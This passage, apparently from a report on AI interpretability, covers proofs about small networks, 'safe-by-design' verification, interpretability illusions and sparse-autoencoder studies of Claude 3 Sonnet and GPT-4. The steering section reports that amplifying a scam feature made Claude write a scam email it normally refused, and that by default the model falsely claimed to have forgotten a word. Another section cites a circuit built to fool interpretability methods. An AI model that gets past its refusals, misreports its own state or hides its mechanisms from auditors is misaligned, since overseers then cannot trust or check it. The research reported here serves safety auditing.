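Shorter proofs guarantee less because they assume the worst about everything they don't calculate. Suppose the right answer's lead over its rivals is the sum of two contributions. When the largest number is 40, the first is +10 and the second is −9 or −8. When it is 20, the first is 0 and the second is +1 or +2. The lead is always at least 1, so the network is always right. But a proof that takes the lowest value of each contribution separately gets $0 + (-9) = -9$ and can guarantee nothing, even though those two values never occur together.

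The averaging trick in the table fixes this. It moves the average of the second contribution (−8.5 for 40 and +1.5 for 20) into the first, which makes the first 1.5 in both cases. The remainder of the second is never below −0.5, so the guaranteed lead is 1, which is exactly right. To use the trick, somebody has to know from interpreting the network that the second contribution depends mostly on the largest number. Using that knowledge raised the guarantee from 35% to 70%.

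Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of the same length, guarantees tended to be stronger for networks that matched the explanation more closely. So researchers can use a proof to grade an explanation, which *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also describes.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs this way to examine a disagreement between two earlier teams over how small networks learn to combine permutations (ways of reordering a set of objects). For 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects, a proof built on one team's account never guaranteed accuracy above 0%, and Wu and colleagues got no useful guarantee from the other account either. A proof built on their own, more detailed account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time that brute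 force took. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half, and many of those networks turned out to work differently from the account, even though they had been trained on the same task in the same way.

This is awkward for anyone who hopes to explain a mechanism once and rely on that explanation for every later model. However, a failed proof is only weak evidence against an explanation. Wu and colleagues accept that the published account of the permutation networks contains real observations and that they may have been needlessly pessimistic in translating it into a proof.

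### Why larger models are harder

The main obstacle Gross and colleagues identified is "compounding structureless errors". An explanation always leaves out some small numbers that look like noise. If nobody knows how this noise combines from one step to the next, a proof has to allow for the worst case. In their one-layer network, simplifying a product of several matrices as a whole caused a small error. When they simplified each matrix separately, the proven limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

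More layers make this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) derives a limit of this form for the error after layer $l$:

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l$$

Here $\delta_l$ is the new error at that layer and $K_l$ is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify an existing error. If every layer adds an error of 0.01 and at most doubles the error it receives, the upper limit on the error is 0.01 after one layer and about 10 after ten, though the actual error may stay tiny throughout.

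*Interactions between crosscoder features* also addresses the need to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. It proposes a general procedure that could, in principle, turn any crosscoder into a proof. A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with one dictionary of features. The researchers tried the procedure on a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. They got meaningful limits for single layers of neurons but none for the whole model, and they describe the procedure as "not yet practically applicable to large models".

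One possible alternative is to estimate how errors typically combine instead of assuming the worst case. If ten errors of 0.01 are independent, they typically add up to about 0.03, not 0.1. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), shows that such reasoning can work. It estimates the average output of wide MLPs, which are plain networks made of layers of neurons, from their parameters alone, and does so more efficiently than running many sample inputs. But these networks were untrained, with random parameters, which is where independence is most plausible. Training creates structure, and errors that are independent on ordinary inputs could still push in the same direction on an input that an attacker has searched for. Such an estimate would be useful evidence about failure rates, but it wouldn't be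 a guarantee.

Full explanations are also scarce. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC's researchers do not think the field is close to fully understanding them. They argue that understanding a network with a few hundred parameters probably has to become "pretty easy" before anyone fully understands one with billions.

Some formal results exist for real language models, but they prove much less. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied the simplified stand-ins, such as sparse autoencoders, that researchers use to interpret models. They proved a limit on how far a stand-in could differ from the model at a given layer when words in a sentence are swapped for synonyms. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the differences grew so large in later layers that the researchers doubt the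 interpretation still means much. Special training cut the proven limit by about 90% at one layer, but even then, only two or three of the 20 most active features provably survived the swaps.

Ladner and Althoff had to treat each layer separately because their tools "do not scale yet to the full model". Their guarantees also apply only near particular sentences, and they concern the accuracy of the interpretation, not the safety of the model's behaviour. According to *Vertex-Softmax* (2026), other guarantees for large language models cover software wrapped around the model, average behaviour over a set of prompts, or rules that a monitor enforces while the model runs, but not the worst case of the network's own computation.

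### Proofs written by AI

AI has become good at writing proofs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that the frontier models of late 2025 "crossed a threshold" in formal proof. These models write proofs in languages such as Lean and Rocq, where a small program checks every step and rejects any wrong proof, so nobody has to trust the AI.

*A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) illustrates how fast this happened. The algorithm learns the rules of a simple machine through queries about it. Early in the project, language models invented theorems that did not exist and left gaps in proofs, so the researchers wrote the core themselves. For a later revision, a coding agent running Claude Opus 5.5 added the theorems stating that the whole program is correct. The human reviewer then only had to check that the theorems matched what people meant.

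This removes much of the labour from proofs like those of Gross and colleagues, but it doesn't make a brute-force proof any shorter, and an AI can only write a compact proof if one exists. Gross and colleagues speculated that there is often no short, human-interpretable reason why errors fail to compound. A proof checker can verify arguments that people can't interpret, though, so an AI might find a usable proof that no person would recognise as an explanation, in which case interpretability would have contributed little to it.

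Somebody would still have to state the theorem. That takes one line for the network that picks the largest number, but it is much harder for a bank's AI assistant.

### Proving the output safe instead

The International AI Safety Report also describes "safe-by-design" systems, for which nobody has to interpret the network at all. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper whose co-authors include Bengio, set out three components:

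- a safety specification, which is a mathematical description of the effects that are acceptable
- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a proven limit on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of translating old software from C into Rust. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to be free of certain security flaws. The world model describes which inputs the program can receive and what an attacker can do. A language model writes the translation, and the verifier tries to prove that it meets the specification. If the proof fails, nobody uses the translation. A proof would hold even if the language model were incompetent or malicious, because it is about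 the program, not the network that wrote it. Dalrymple and colleagues say a guarantee is possible "even if the AI system remains uninterpretable".

Researchers could still use interpretability to extract an algorithm that a network has learned, rewrite it as ordinary code and verify the code. Dalrymple and colleagues also want the world model to be understandable, since people have to judge whether it is correct.

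The specification or the world model may be wrong, in which case even a flawless proof guarantees the wrong thing. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this problem at length. Harm lacks the fairly clear standard of correctness that a translated program has. Designers can instead write a rule about something measurable that usually goes along with harm, but a capable system optimising under that rule may find harmful actions that satisfy it. To judge whether a chatbot's advice is harmful, the world model would need to contain a great many facts about people's lives.

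Errors in the world model also add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that has a chance of at most $\epsilon$ of being wrong at each step. A system proven safe for $n$ steps is then safe in reality with a probability of at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

Over a thousand steps, the guarantee is 99.9% if $\epsilon$ is one in a million, but 37% if it is one in a thousand. The guarantee also depends on estimating $\epsilon$, which is hard for situations that have never occurred.

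Their main reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least lets people inspect them. That is a good reason to write assumptions down, but it doesn't show that anyone can make them accurate enough. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This seems weaker, because ruling out every route to harm requires more of a world model than finding one plan that works.

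The approach is most convincing where the task is narrow. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and login systems that provably admit only users with the right credentials. Their more ambitious examples include a household robot whose specification is that no harm comes to humans, and a medical adviser, which would need a mathematical model of the human body.

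Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding work on this approach, initially under Dalrymple. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the original plan, in early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the applied part of the programme was meant to use AI in physical systems with quantitative safety guarantees, but its main focus has since moved to cybersecurity. ARIA is now putting £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help prove real-world software and hardware correct. Specifications and world models are much easier to write for code than for a household robot.

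## Explanations of models that proved misleading

Researchers can use brute force to expose a wrong explanation of a very small network, but they have no such check for a large language model. In May 2024, Bengio and the writing group called this a "persistent problem". They wrote that it is difficult to ensure that an interpretation is correct without an "objective standard to compare to".

The International AI Safety Report cites published cases of interpretability illusions, which are convincing but wrong explanations of how a model works, and of explanations that failed basic checks or didn't help in practice. Four of these studies appear in the reference lists of both the May 2024 and January 2025 editions. One tested pictures that supposedly show what an image classifier looked at, one examined single neurons, one compared where a model stores a fact with where to edit it, and one found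 a flaw in a standard experiment. Google researchers wrote or co-wrote three of the four, which means that much of this criticism comes from within the field.

### Saliency maps that barely depended on the model

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier's decision. If the model labels a photograph as a junco, a small bird, the map might show the bird's outline in bright pixels. The simplest kind of map plots the gradient

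$$E(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

where $x$ is the image and $S$ is the model's score for "junco". It shows how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Other methods alter this calculation to get cleaner pictures. Guided Backpropagation, for instance, sets negative values to zero as it works back through the layers.

If a saliency map explains what a model has learned, it should change when the model loses that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* on several networks, including a large image classifier called Inception v3. They replaced its weights with random numbers, block by block from the output down, until nothing learned remained. At each stage they redrew the maps and measured their similarity to the originals. The maps from plain gradients and from a method called GradCAM changed, but those from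 Guided Backpropagation and from a combined method, Guided GradCAM, showed no change however much of the model was random.

In another test, the researchers shuffled the labels in the training data. The networks could then only memorise, so they reached over 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence for the network's answer. Adebayo and colleagues compare this to medical scans, where an explanation that stays the same after somebody assigns the diagnoses at random does not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

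The failing methods looked convincing because their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that needs neither a model nor training data. People saw the outline of a bird and assumed that the model had relied on the bird. Methods that multiply the gradient by the input have a related problem. In images of handwritten digits, the background pixels are zero, so the product is zero there and the digit's shape appears whatever the model does. These maps still looked right after randomisation. But when the researchers distinguished pixels that counted for the answer from those that counted against it, the correlation with the original maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

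A plausible picture is therefore no evidence that the model used the highlighted pixels. Passing the randomisation test only shows that a map depends somehow on the model's weights. Failing it is not conclusive either, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2021 critique, found that the result depends on the data. Guided Backpropagation also passed when tested on images that contained several objects, where it was known which object determined the label. The paper adds that in general nobody knows what the "correct" saliency map is, so tests of explanations lack a standard just as the explanations do.

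### A neuron with a different meaning in each dataset

To find out what a neuron in a language model responds to, researchers often run a large collection of text through the model and look for a pattern in the sentences that activate the neuron most strongly. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this with BERT, an early language model from Google, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. When they used questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 in the last layer were questions about the meaning of songs. From these sentences alone, a researcher might conclude that the neuron responds to songs.

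However, when the same model was given passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences for the same neuron each began with a date and reported an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. When it was given sentences from novels, the top sentences described people taking things out of coats, pockets and briefcases.

To see how common this was, the researchers took 624,712 sentences from four collections. Two people read each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it contained top sentences or random ones.

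| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Sets in which both readers saw a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Most strongly activated a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Scored highest on a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| At random | 29 | 14% |

A random direction here is an arbitrary weighted mixture of all the neurons. Nobody had reason to think these mixtures meant anything, yet the readers found patterns in them as often as in the neurons. Each neuron also showed an average of about 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

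Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the geometry of the activations. Each collection occupies its own region, separate enough for a simple classifier to tell which collection a sentence came from. Within a region, BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. The sentences farthest along almost any direction within a region are therefore similar to one another, whatever the direction means elsewhere. Differences between readers also contributed, as some saw patterns much more readily than others, with one finding 0.56 per set and another 1.6.

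Some meanings did appear in all four collections. The researchers sorted sentences into five bands by how strongly they activated a neuron, and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from band to band. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed this pattern, but only 1.9% showed it in all four. Chance would produce about 1.7% in one collection and almost none in all four, so the relationships found in all four are real. But more than nine in ten of the relationships found in one collection were missing from at least one of the others.

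Suppose a team uses a bank's chat logs to find a neuron that responds to requests for other people's balances, and wants to use it as an alarm. If the logs contain only short questions, the neuron might respond to something unrelated when a customer pastes in a long email, or fail to respond to a request for a stranger's balance. The BERT study recommends testing on several datasets, which would catch many such errors. It can't help with text unlike anything in the datasets, which an attacker could write.

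### Locating a fact and editing it

If a developer wants to correct or remove something a model knows, it seems sensible to find out first where the model stores it. A method called Causal Tracing is meant to do this, and it works in three steps:

1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". In one example, the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 92%.
2. Add random noise to the numbers that stand for "The Space Needle". The probability fell to 0.1%.
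3. Run the noisy prompt again, but restore the original activations at one position and a few neighbouring layers. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, those activations carry the fact.

The tracing effect is the size of the recovery. ROME changes a fact by editing the weights of a single layer, chosen on the basis of average tracing effects.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this choice fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, stated correctly, and edited each one at several layers to make the model give a false answer, such as that a university in Madrid is in Sweden. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work best where the tracing effect is strongest. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close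 to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing effect for each fact raised this to 94.8%.

ROME worked at almost every layer, which may have left little variation for tracing to explain. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. But tracing was hardly more useful when editing success varied more. The researchers also tried other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and three other editing methods. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in editing success on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Even in a task that they had designed to resemble tracing, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose one.

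Hase and colleagues think tracing can still show where a model carries a fact while it processes a prompt, but that this need not be the best place to change the answer. They suggest that information builds up over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. They tested only simple facts, on two models that are small by today's standards, and warn that the result may not hold for larger ones.

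In many earlier studies, researchers edited a component and took the resulting change in behaviour as confirmation that they had found the right one. If edits also work in places where the fact is not stored, a successful edit is weak evidence that the fact was stored there. A developer who edits one layer to remove dangerous knowledge, and finds that the model no longer produces it, has not shown that the knowledge was in that layer. In January 2025 Bengio and the writing group concluded that the best interpretability tools had "not yet proven useful and reliable" for editing a model's behaviour.

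### Intervening on the supposed mechanism

Changing a part of the model is still the most direct way to test a claim about what that part does. The standard experiment is activation patching. A researcher runs the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activation of one component, then runs "The Colosseum is in" with that component's activation replaced by the saved one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component can affect the answer, which a correlation alone could not show.

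Researchers often want to be more precise and patch a single direction within the activation, because a whole component can encode many things at once. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can go wrong. Imagine a component with an activation of just two numbers. The first is different for the two landmarks, but no later part of the model uses it. The second would push the answer towards "Paris" if it were high, but it is zero for both landmarks:

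$$a_{\text{Eiffel}} = (2,\,0), \qquad a_{\text{Colosseum}} = (0,\,0)$$

Neither number tells the rest of the model which landmark is in the prompt, and patching either one alone does nothing. Now patch along the diagonal direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The Eiffel Tower activation measures $\sqrt{2}$ in this direction and the Colosseum activation measures 0, so the patched activation is

$$a_{\text{Colosseum}} + (\sqrt{2} - 0)\,v = (1,\,1)$$

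The second number has gone from 0 to 1, and the model outputs "Paris". The patch has opened a pathway that the model doesn't use for either prompt, which makes it look as if the diagonal direction stores the landmark's location.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in real language models. In one task, a model must identify which of two people in a sentence receives something. An automated search found a direction in one layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although earlier work had shown that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They also showed that patching a fact along one direction is roughly equivalent to an edit like ROME's. This would explain why such edits work in layers that don't store the fact.

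In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute that these are illusions. They object that the definition is too broad because it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations, and they attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov's team trained and evaluated its searches. They also credit the work with moving the field forward, and Geiger is listed as a co-author of the conference version that the International AI Safety Report cites. The dispute seems to be more about which explanations count as illusions than about whether a patch can mislead.

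Interventions can also miss important components. Makelov and colleagues cite research in which disabling one component caused a normally dormant backup to take over, making the disabled component seem unimportant when it was not. A careful experiment therefore needs more than one successful patch. For the task with two names, the same team also searched the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. They found a direction there that does encode the positions, and confirmed this with further experiments on how the model uses it. They could do this because earlier researchers had worked out by hand roughly where the information should be, which is rarely the case for behaviour that worries safety teams.

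### Prediction, known answers and practical use

People can also come to trust an explanation because it correctly predicts what a model will do with new inputs. Suppose a team believes that the bank's assistant refuses a request when the name on the account is different from the customer's. The team could write 1,000 new prompts, predict the response to each and check the predictions. If 990 are right, the explanation clearly captures something about the assistant's behavior. However, the assistant might refuse whenever a prompt contains two names, which would produce nearly the same results. To tell which explanation is right, the team needs prompts for which the two lead to different predictions, such as one in which a customer with a joint account mentions her husband by name.

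This test doesn't cover inputs that nobody thought to try. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, a 2023 paper, cautions that common approaches can lead to misleading conclusions about how simplified versions of a model generalise. Researchers who study a simplified version need to check that it still matches the original on unfamiliar inputs.

Researchers can also create the missing standard by deliberately building a fault into a model and checking whether a method finds it. The 2021 critique of saliency tests used multi-object images in a similar way, since the researchers knew in advance which object the map should highlight. Teams have since applied the idea to safety audits of language models.

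A test with known answers can measure a method's success rate, but usually on a small sample. If a method finds nine out of ten planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 55% to over 99%. That range applies only to faults like the planted ones. People tend to plant faults they can describe, and training may produce others they can't. A method's record on planted faults is also a poor guide if somebody is trying to hide a fault. Makelov and colleagues cite research in which a team built a circuit into a model to fool interpretability methods.

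The most practical test of an explanation is whether it helps with a real task. Bengio and the writing group adopted this standard in May 2024, writing that interpretations need to be "demonstrably useful for some downstream task". Comparing a method with a simpler one is also important, because a complicated method can do well at a task that was easy anyway. In one such comparison, the rule "always edit an early-to-middle layer" did better than Causal Tracing. Researchers have since made similar comparisons for sparse autoencoders.

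An explanation can be useful without being true, though. Astronomers predicted eclipses for centuries with a model that put the Earth at the centre of the universe. Conversely, the tracing results may be correct about where GPT-J carries its facts, even though they don't help in choosing a layer to edit. A false but useful explanation may be good enough for finding faults but is risky in a safety argument.

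### Whether explanations have become more reliable

In a well-known neuroscience study, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Because of faulty statistics, the standard analyses of the time found regions of its brain that predicted social emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a position paper from December 2025, argues that interpretability has the same problem. It cites evidence that plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, can come from methods like saliency maps, but also from probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses.

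A simple classifier, such as a probe, can give misleading results. Even an untrained network turns different sentences into different numbers, and a classifier can often use those numbers to tell questions from statements. Its success then reflects the sentences and the classifier, and nothing the network has learned. Searching through many candidates makes false findings more likely. If an analyst checks 10,000 features for a link with leaked balances and accepts any result that would occur by chance 5% of the time, about 500 features will pass even if none is related to leaks.

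The salmon paper's proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state how uncertain it is and test it against specific alternatives. They would also ask whether the data could single out one explanation, since several may fit equally well.

It is hard to tell from these studies whether explanations have become more reliable, because each one tested a different method on a different model. In 2018, the methods that failed with random weights were ways of drawing saliency maps. By the end of 2025, the list of failures also included the main tools for studying language models. The problem Adebayo and colleagues identified has therefore not gone away, though the newer tools aren't necessarily worse, and a position paper that collects failures cannot show how often they occur.

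Researchers have made more obvious progress in learning what to check. An interpretability team can now compare its result with the same analysis of an untrained network, try several datasets, confirm an intervention with further experiments and include a simpler method for comparison. The first check also takes little compute, because the comparison network does not have to be trained. If a developer's safety argument relies on an interpretation of a model's activations, an auditor can reasonably ask what the same method finds in a random network.

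## Concepts found inside large language models with sparse autoencoders

The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 credited interpretability research with progress mostly in finding features, which are recognisable concepts in a model's activations. Researchers can now find millions of features automatically, including one for errors in code and another that responds to texts about drugs and other harms. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Soon after that edition was finished, several teams compared sparse autoencoders with simpler tools on practical tasks, and the simpler tools did better in most of the comparisons.

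### Why one neuron serves many concepts

A layer of a language model may have thousands of neurons, but the texts it processes involve millions of people, places and ideas. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) started from two hypotheses about how a layer represents so many concepts. The first is that each concept is a direction in the activations. The second, called superposition, is that these directions are nearly, but not exactly, at right angles, which leaves room for far more of them than exact right angles would allow.

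On a flat page, only two directions can be at right angles to each other. In a space of 10,000 dimensions, two directions picked at random are nearly always close to a right angle, with a typical overlap of about 1%, so millions of them can coexist. Each direction draws on many neurons and each neuron contributes to many directions, which is why a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. The overlaps cause little interference when only a few concepts are active at once, which is true of most text, since a sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, rarely also involves immunology.

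Templeton and colleagues consider superposition a useful theory but admit that researchers have not tested it much.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is right, neurons are the wrong unit of analysis, and researchers have to recover the directions instead. A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation $x$ as

$$x \approx \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a fixed starting point, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is active, which is never negative. The directions are the same for every input, but the strengths are not. The autoencoder computes each strength with a simple rule, $f_i = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + c_i)$, where training sets the numbers $w_i$ and $c_i$ along with the directions. If every $d_i$ has length 1, training minimises the average of

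$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes active features, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of features at once for every word, which would make them hard to interpret.

The toy layer with two neurons and three meanings of "balance" shows what the penalty does. Let the account meaning be the direction $(1,0)$, the scales meaning $(0,1)$ and the gymnast meaning $(0.71,\,0.71)$. The activation is also $(0.71,\,0.71)$, which could come from the gymnast meaning alone or from the other two together. With $b = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the best version of each explanation costs:

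| Explanation | Strengths | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gymnast | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.095 | 0.098 |
| Account and scales | 0.66 and 0.66 | 0.005 | 0.131 | 0.136 |

The gymnast explanation is simpler because it needs only one feature. Choosing it is usually right if people seldom write about accounts and scales together. But if the text was about a shopkeeper checking her account before buying a pair of scales, the explanation is wrong, and no one could detect the mistake from the activation.

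The table also shows a side effect of the penalty. The true strength of the gymnast meaning was 1, but the sum of error and penalty is lowest at 0.95, because lowering the strength that far reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error. This shrinkage affects every active feature, and Templeton and colleagues believe it significantly harms the method.

Training uses only activations, so the features come without names. To name one, a person or another language model reads the texts on which it is most active and writes a description. These descriptions can easily be wrong, as the study of BERT's neurons showed. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automatic scoring method rated the explanation "stop" highly, although the feature is inactive on most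 uses of that word.

### The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Until 2024, researchers had used sparse autoencoders mostly on small models, and nobody knew whether the method would work on a commercial one. Anthropic and OpenAI each tried it that spring on a model that is now several generations old.

| | Anthropic, May 2024 | OpenAI, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 |
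| Layer | Halfway through | Five sixths of the way through |
| Largest dictionary | 34 million features | 16 million features |
| Features never active in 10 million tokens | 65% | 7% |
| Quality of reconstruction | At least 65% of the variance | Equal to a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power |

Anthropic's largest dictionary had only about 12 million working features because so many were dead. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. OpenAI changed the training, which prevented most dead features. It also replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps only the $k$ strongest features for each token and sets the rest to zero, which removes the shrinkage.

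Many of the features in Claude 3 Sonnet were very general. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Chinese, Russian and Greek text, and also in photographs, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. The feature for errors in code responded to the variable "right" misspelled as "rihgt" in Python, C or Scheme, but not to the same misspelling in English walking directions. It also responded to division by zero and to adding a string to a number. Templeton and colleagues found almost no single neurons that behaved like their features. For 82% of the features they checked, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation with the feature above 0.3.

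The two measures of reconstruction in the table are hard to compare. Anthropic's is the share of the variation in activations that the dictionary accounts for:

$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. OpenAI's measure is more practical. Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place of the real activations, and found that it predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. On a more common measure, the same autoencoder scores 98.2%. That measure compares the damage with what happens when researchers set all the activations to zero, which wrecks the model, so even a poor reconstruction gets a high score. A safety argument that quoted the 98.2% would sound much stronger than one that quoted the 10%.

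Gao and colleagues also found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same accuracy. Many of GPT-4's features still responded to a mixture of things.

### Steering a model with its features

Researchers can test whether a feature affects the model's behaviour by changing its strength while the model is running, a method called steering. They split the activation into its features and the remainder that the dictionary did not reconstruct, set one feature to a chosen value, add everything back together and run the later layers as usual.

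When Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. When they turned up the code error feature, the model produced an error message for a program that had no errors. When they set the same feature to a strongly negative value, the model responded to a program with a real bug by giving the output that the correct version would have produced.

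Other tests were more relevant to safety. Claude normally refused to write an email asking a stranger for money, but wrote one when the researchers amplified a feature for scam emails. In another test, a user asked the model to forget a word. By default it claimed to have done so, which is impossible while the word is still in its context. When the researchers amplified a feature for internal conflict, the model repeated the word and explained that it could not forget it.

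These experiments show that the features influence the output in ways that fit their descriptions, which top-scoring texts cannot show. But the researchers often set features to five or ten times the highest value they had recorded in ordinary use, and in one case up to 20 times. A feature that can make Claude write a scam when set to ten times its maximum may play no part in how Claude normally handles such requests. As with activation patching, the intervention may open a pathway that the model does not otherwise use.

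A feature that is active in ordinary use can also be misread. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude how it was doing and what was going on in its head, the most active features included one for people who answer "I'm fine" insincerely, one for ghosts and souls, and one for AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. The researchers warn against reading malice into this, since a model may well use the concept of dangerous AI to explain that it was trained to be harmless. They also write that their work does not show that any features are "*actually* useful for safety", only that many might be.

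### What the dictionary leaves out

An exact account of an activation has one more term than the approximation:

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i + e$$

The remainder $e$ is whatever the features do not capture, which in Claude 3 Sonnet was up to 35% of the variance. The model's later layers still receive all of it. A safety team at the bank might search a dictionary for a feature that means "another customer's balance" and find none, or find one that never activates in 10,000 conversations. A mechanism that leaks balances could still be in $e$.

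Training systematically tends to leave out rare concepts, so $e$ may matter more to the safety team than random noise would. If two concepts each add a component of length 1 to the activations when they occur, leaving out one that occurs once in a thousand tokens adds $10^{-3}$ to the average squared error, while leaving out one that occurs once in a billion adds only $10^{-9}$. With a limited number of features, training will represent the common concept, even if the safety team is looking for the rare one.

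Templeton and colleagues used chemical elements, cities, animals and foods to measure how a concept's frequency in the data affects whether it gets its own feature. A concept had a 50% chance of getting one when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working features. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary of about a billion working features, roughly 80 times as many as their largest dictionary had. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

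A model can also express a concept through a combination of features, so the missing boroughs may not have been in the remainder. Templeton and colleagues point out that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together specify New York City. Someone searching for a single New York City feature would find none, even if the reconstruction were perfect. Larger dictionaries also divide concepts differently. The dictionary of one million features had one for San Francisco, the dictionary of four million had two, and the largest had eleven, so a developer who switched off one of the eleven would leave the other ten in place.

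A high share of explained variance is poor evidence that a dictionary is complete. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial data built from known features. Three of the four leading designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. Real activations may have a different structure, so these figures may not carry over to a language model, but they show that an autoencoder can reconstruct most of an activation from the wrong features.

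Even the features that researchers do find are hard to test fully. Templeton and colleagues could check specificity, which is whether the concept is present when the feature is active. They found it much harder to check sensitivity, which is whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present. With high specificity, someone monitoring a model could trust that an active feature indicates the concept, but they would also need high sensitivity to conclude anything from an inactive one.

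More computing power would help, but Templeton and colleagues think they may be orders of magnitude short of finding all the features. They estimate that finding them all in every layer with 2024 methods would take much more computing power than training the model did. They see some grounds for optimism in how well features generalise. A feature for security flaws responded both to general discussions of such flaws and to specific examples in code. If that is typical, a dictionary trained on general discussion of a danger might also pick up instances that nobody has seen before.

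### Tracing a computation through features

A list of active features shows which concepts are present but not how the model gets from one to the next. In their 2024 study, Templeton and colleagues made a first attempt at this with the prompt "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". The correct answer is Sacramento, and they compared it with Albany, another capital that the model considered likely. For each feature they estimated

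$$\text{attribution}_i = f_i \,(g \cdot d_i)$$

where $g$ shows how the model's preference for Sacramento over Albany would change with each number in the activation. A feature gets a high attribution if it is active and also points in a direction that favours Sacramento. The researchers then set each feature to zero in turn to check the estimates.

The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which match the steps a person would go through. Someone looking only at the most active features would have missed most of these, since the Lakers feature ranked 70th by activity and the California feature 97th. When the prompt asked for the team's biggest rival instead, the California feature had little effect, as expected. Templeton and colleagues call the example "somewhat cherry-picked", and for some other prompts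 they found no interesting intermediate steps.

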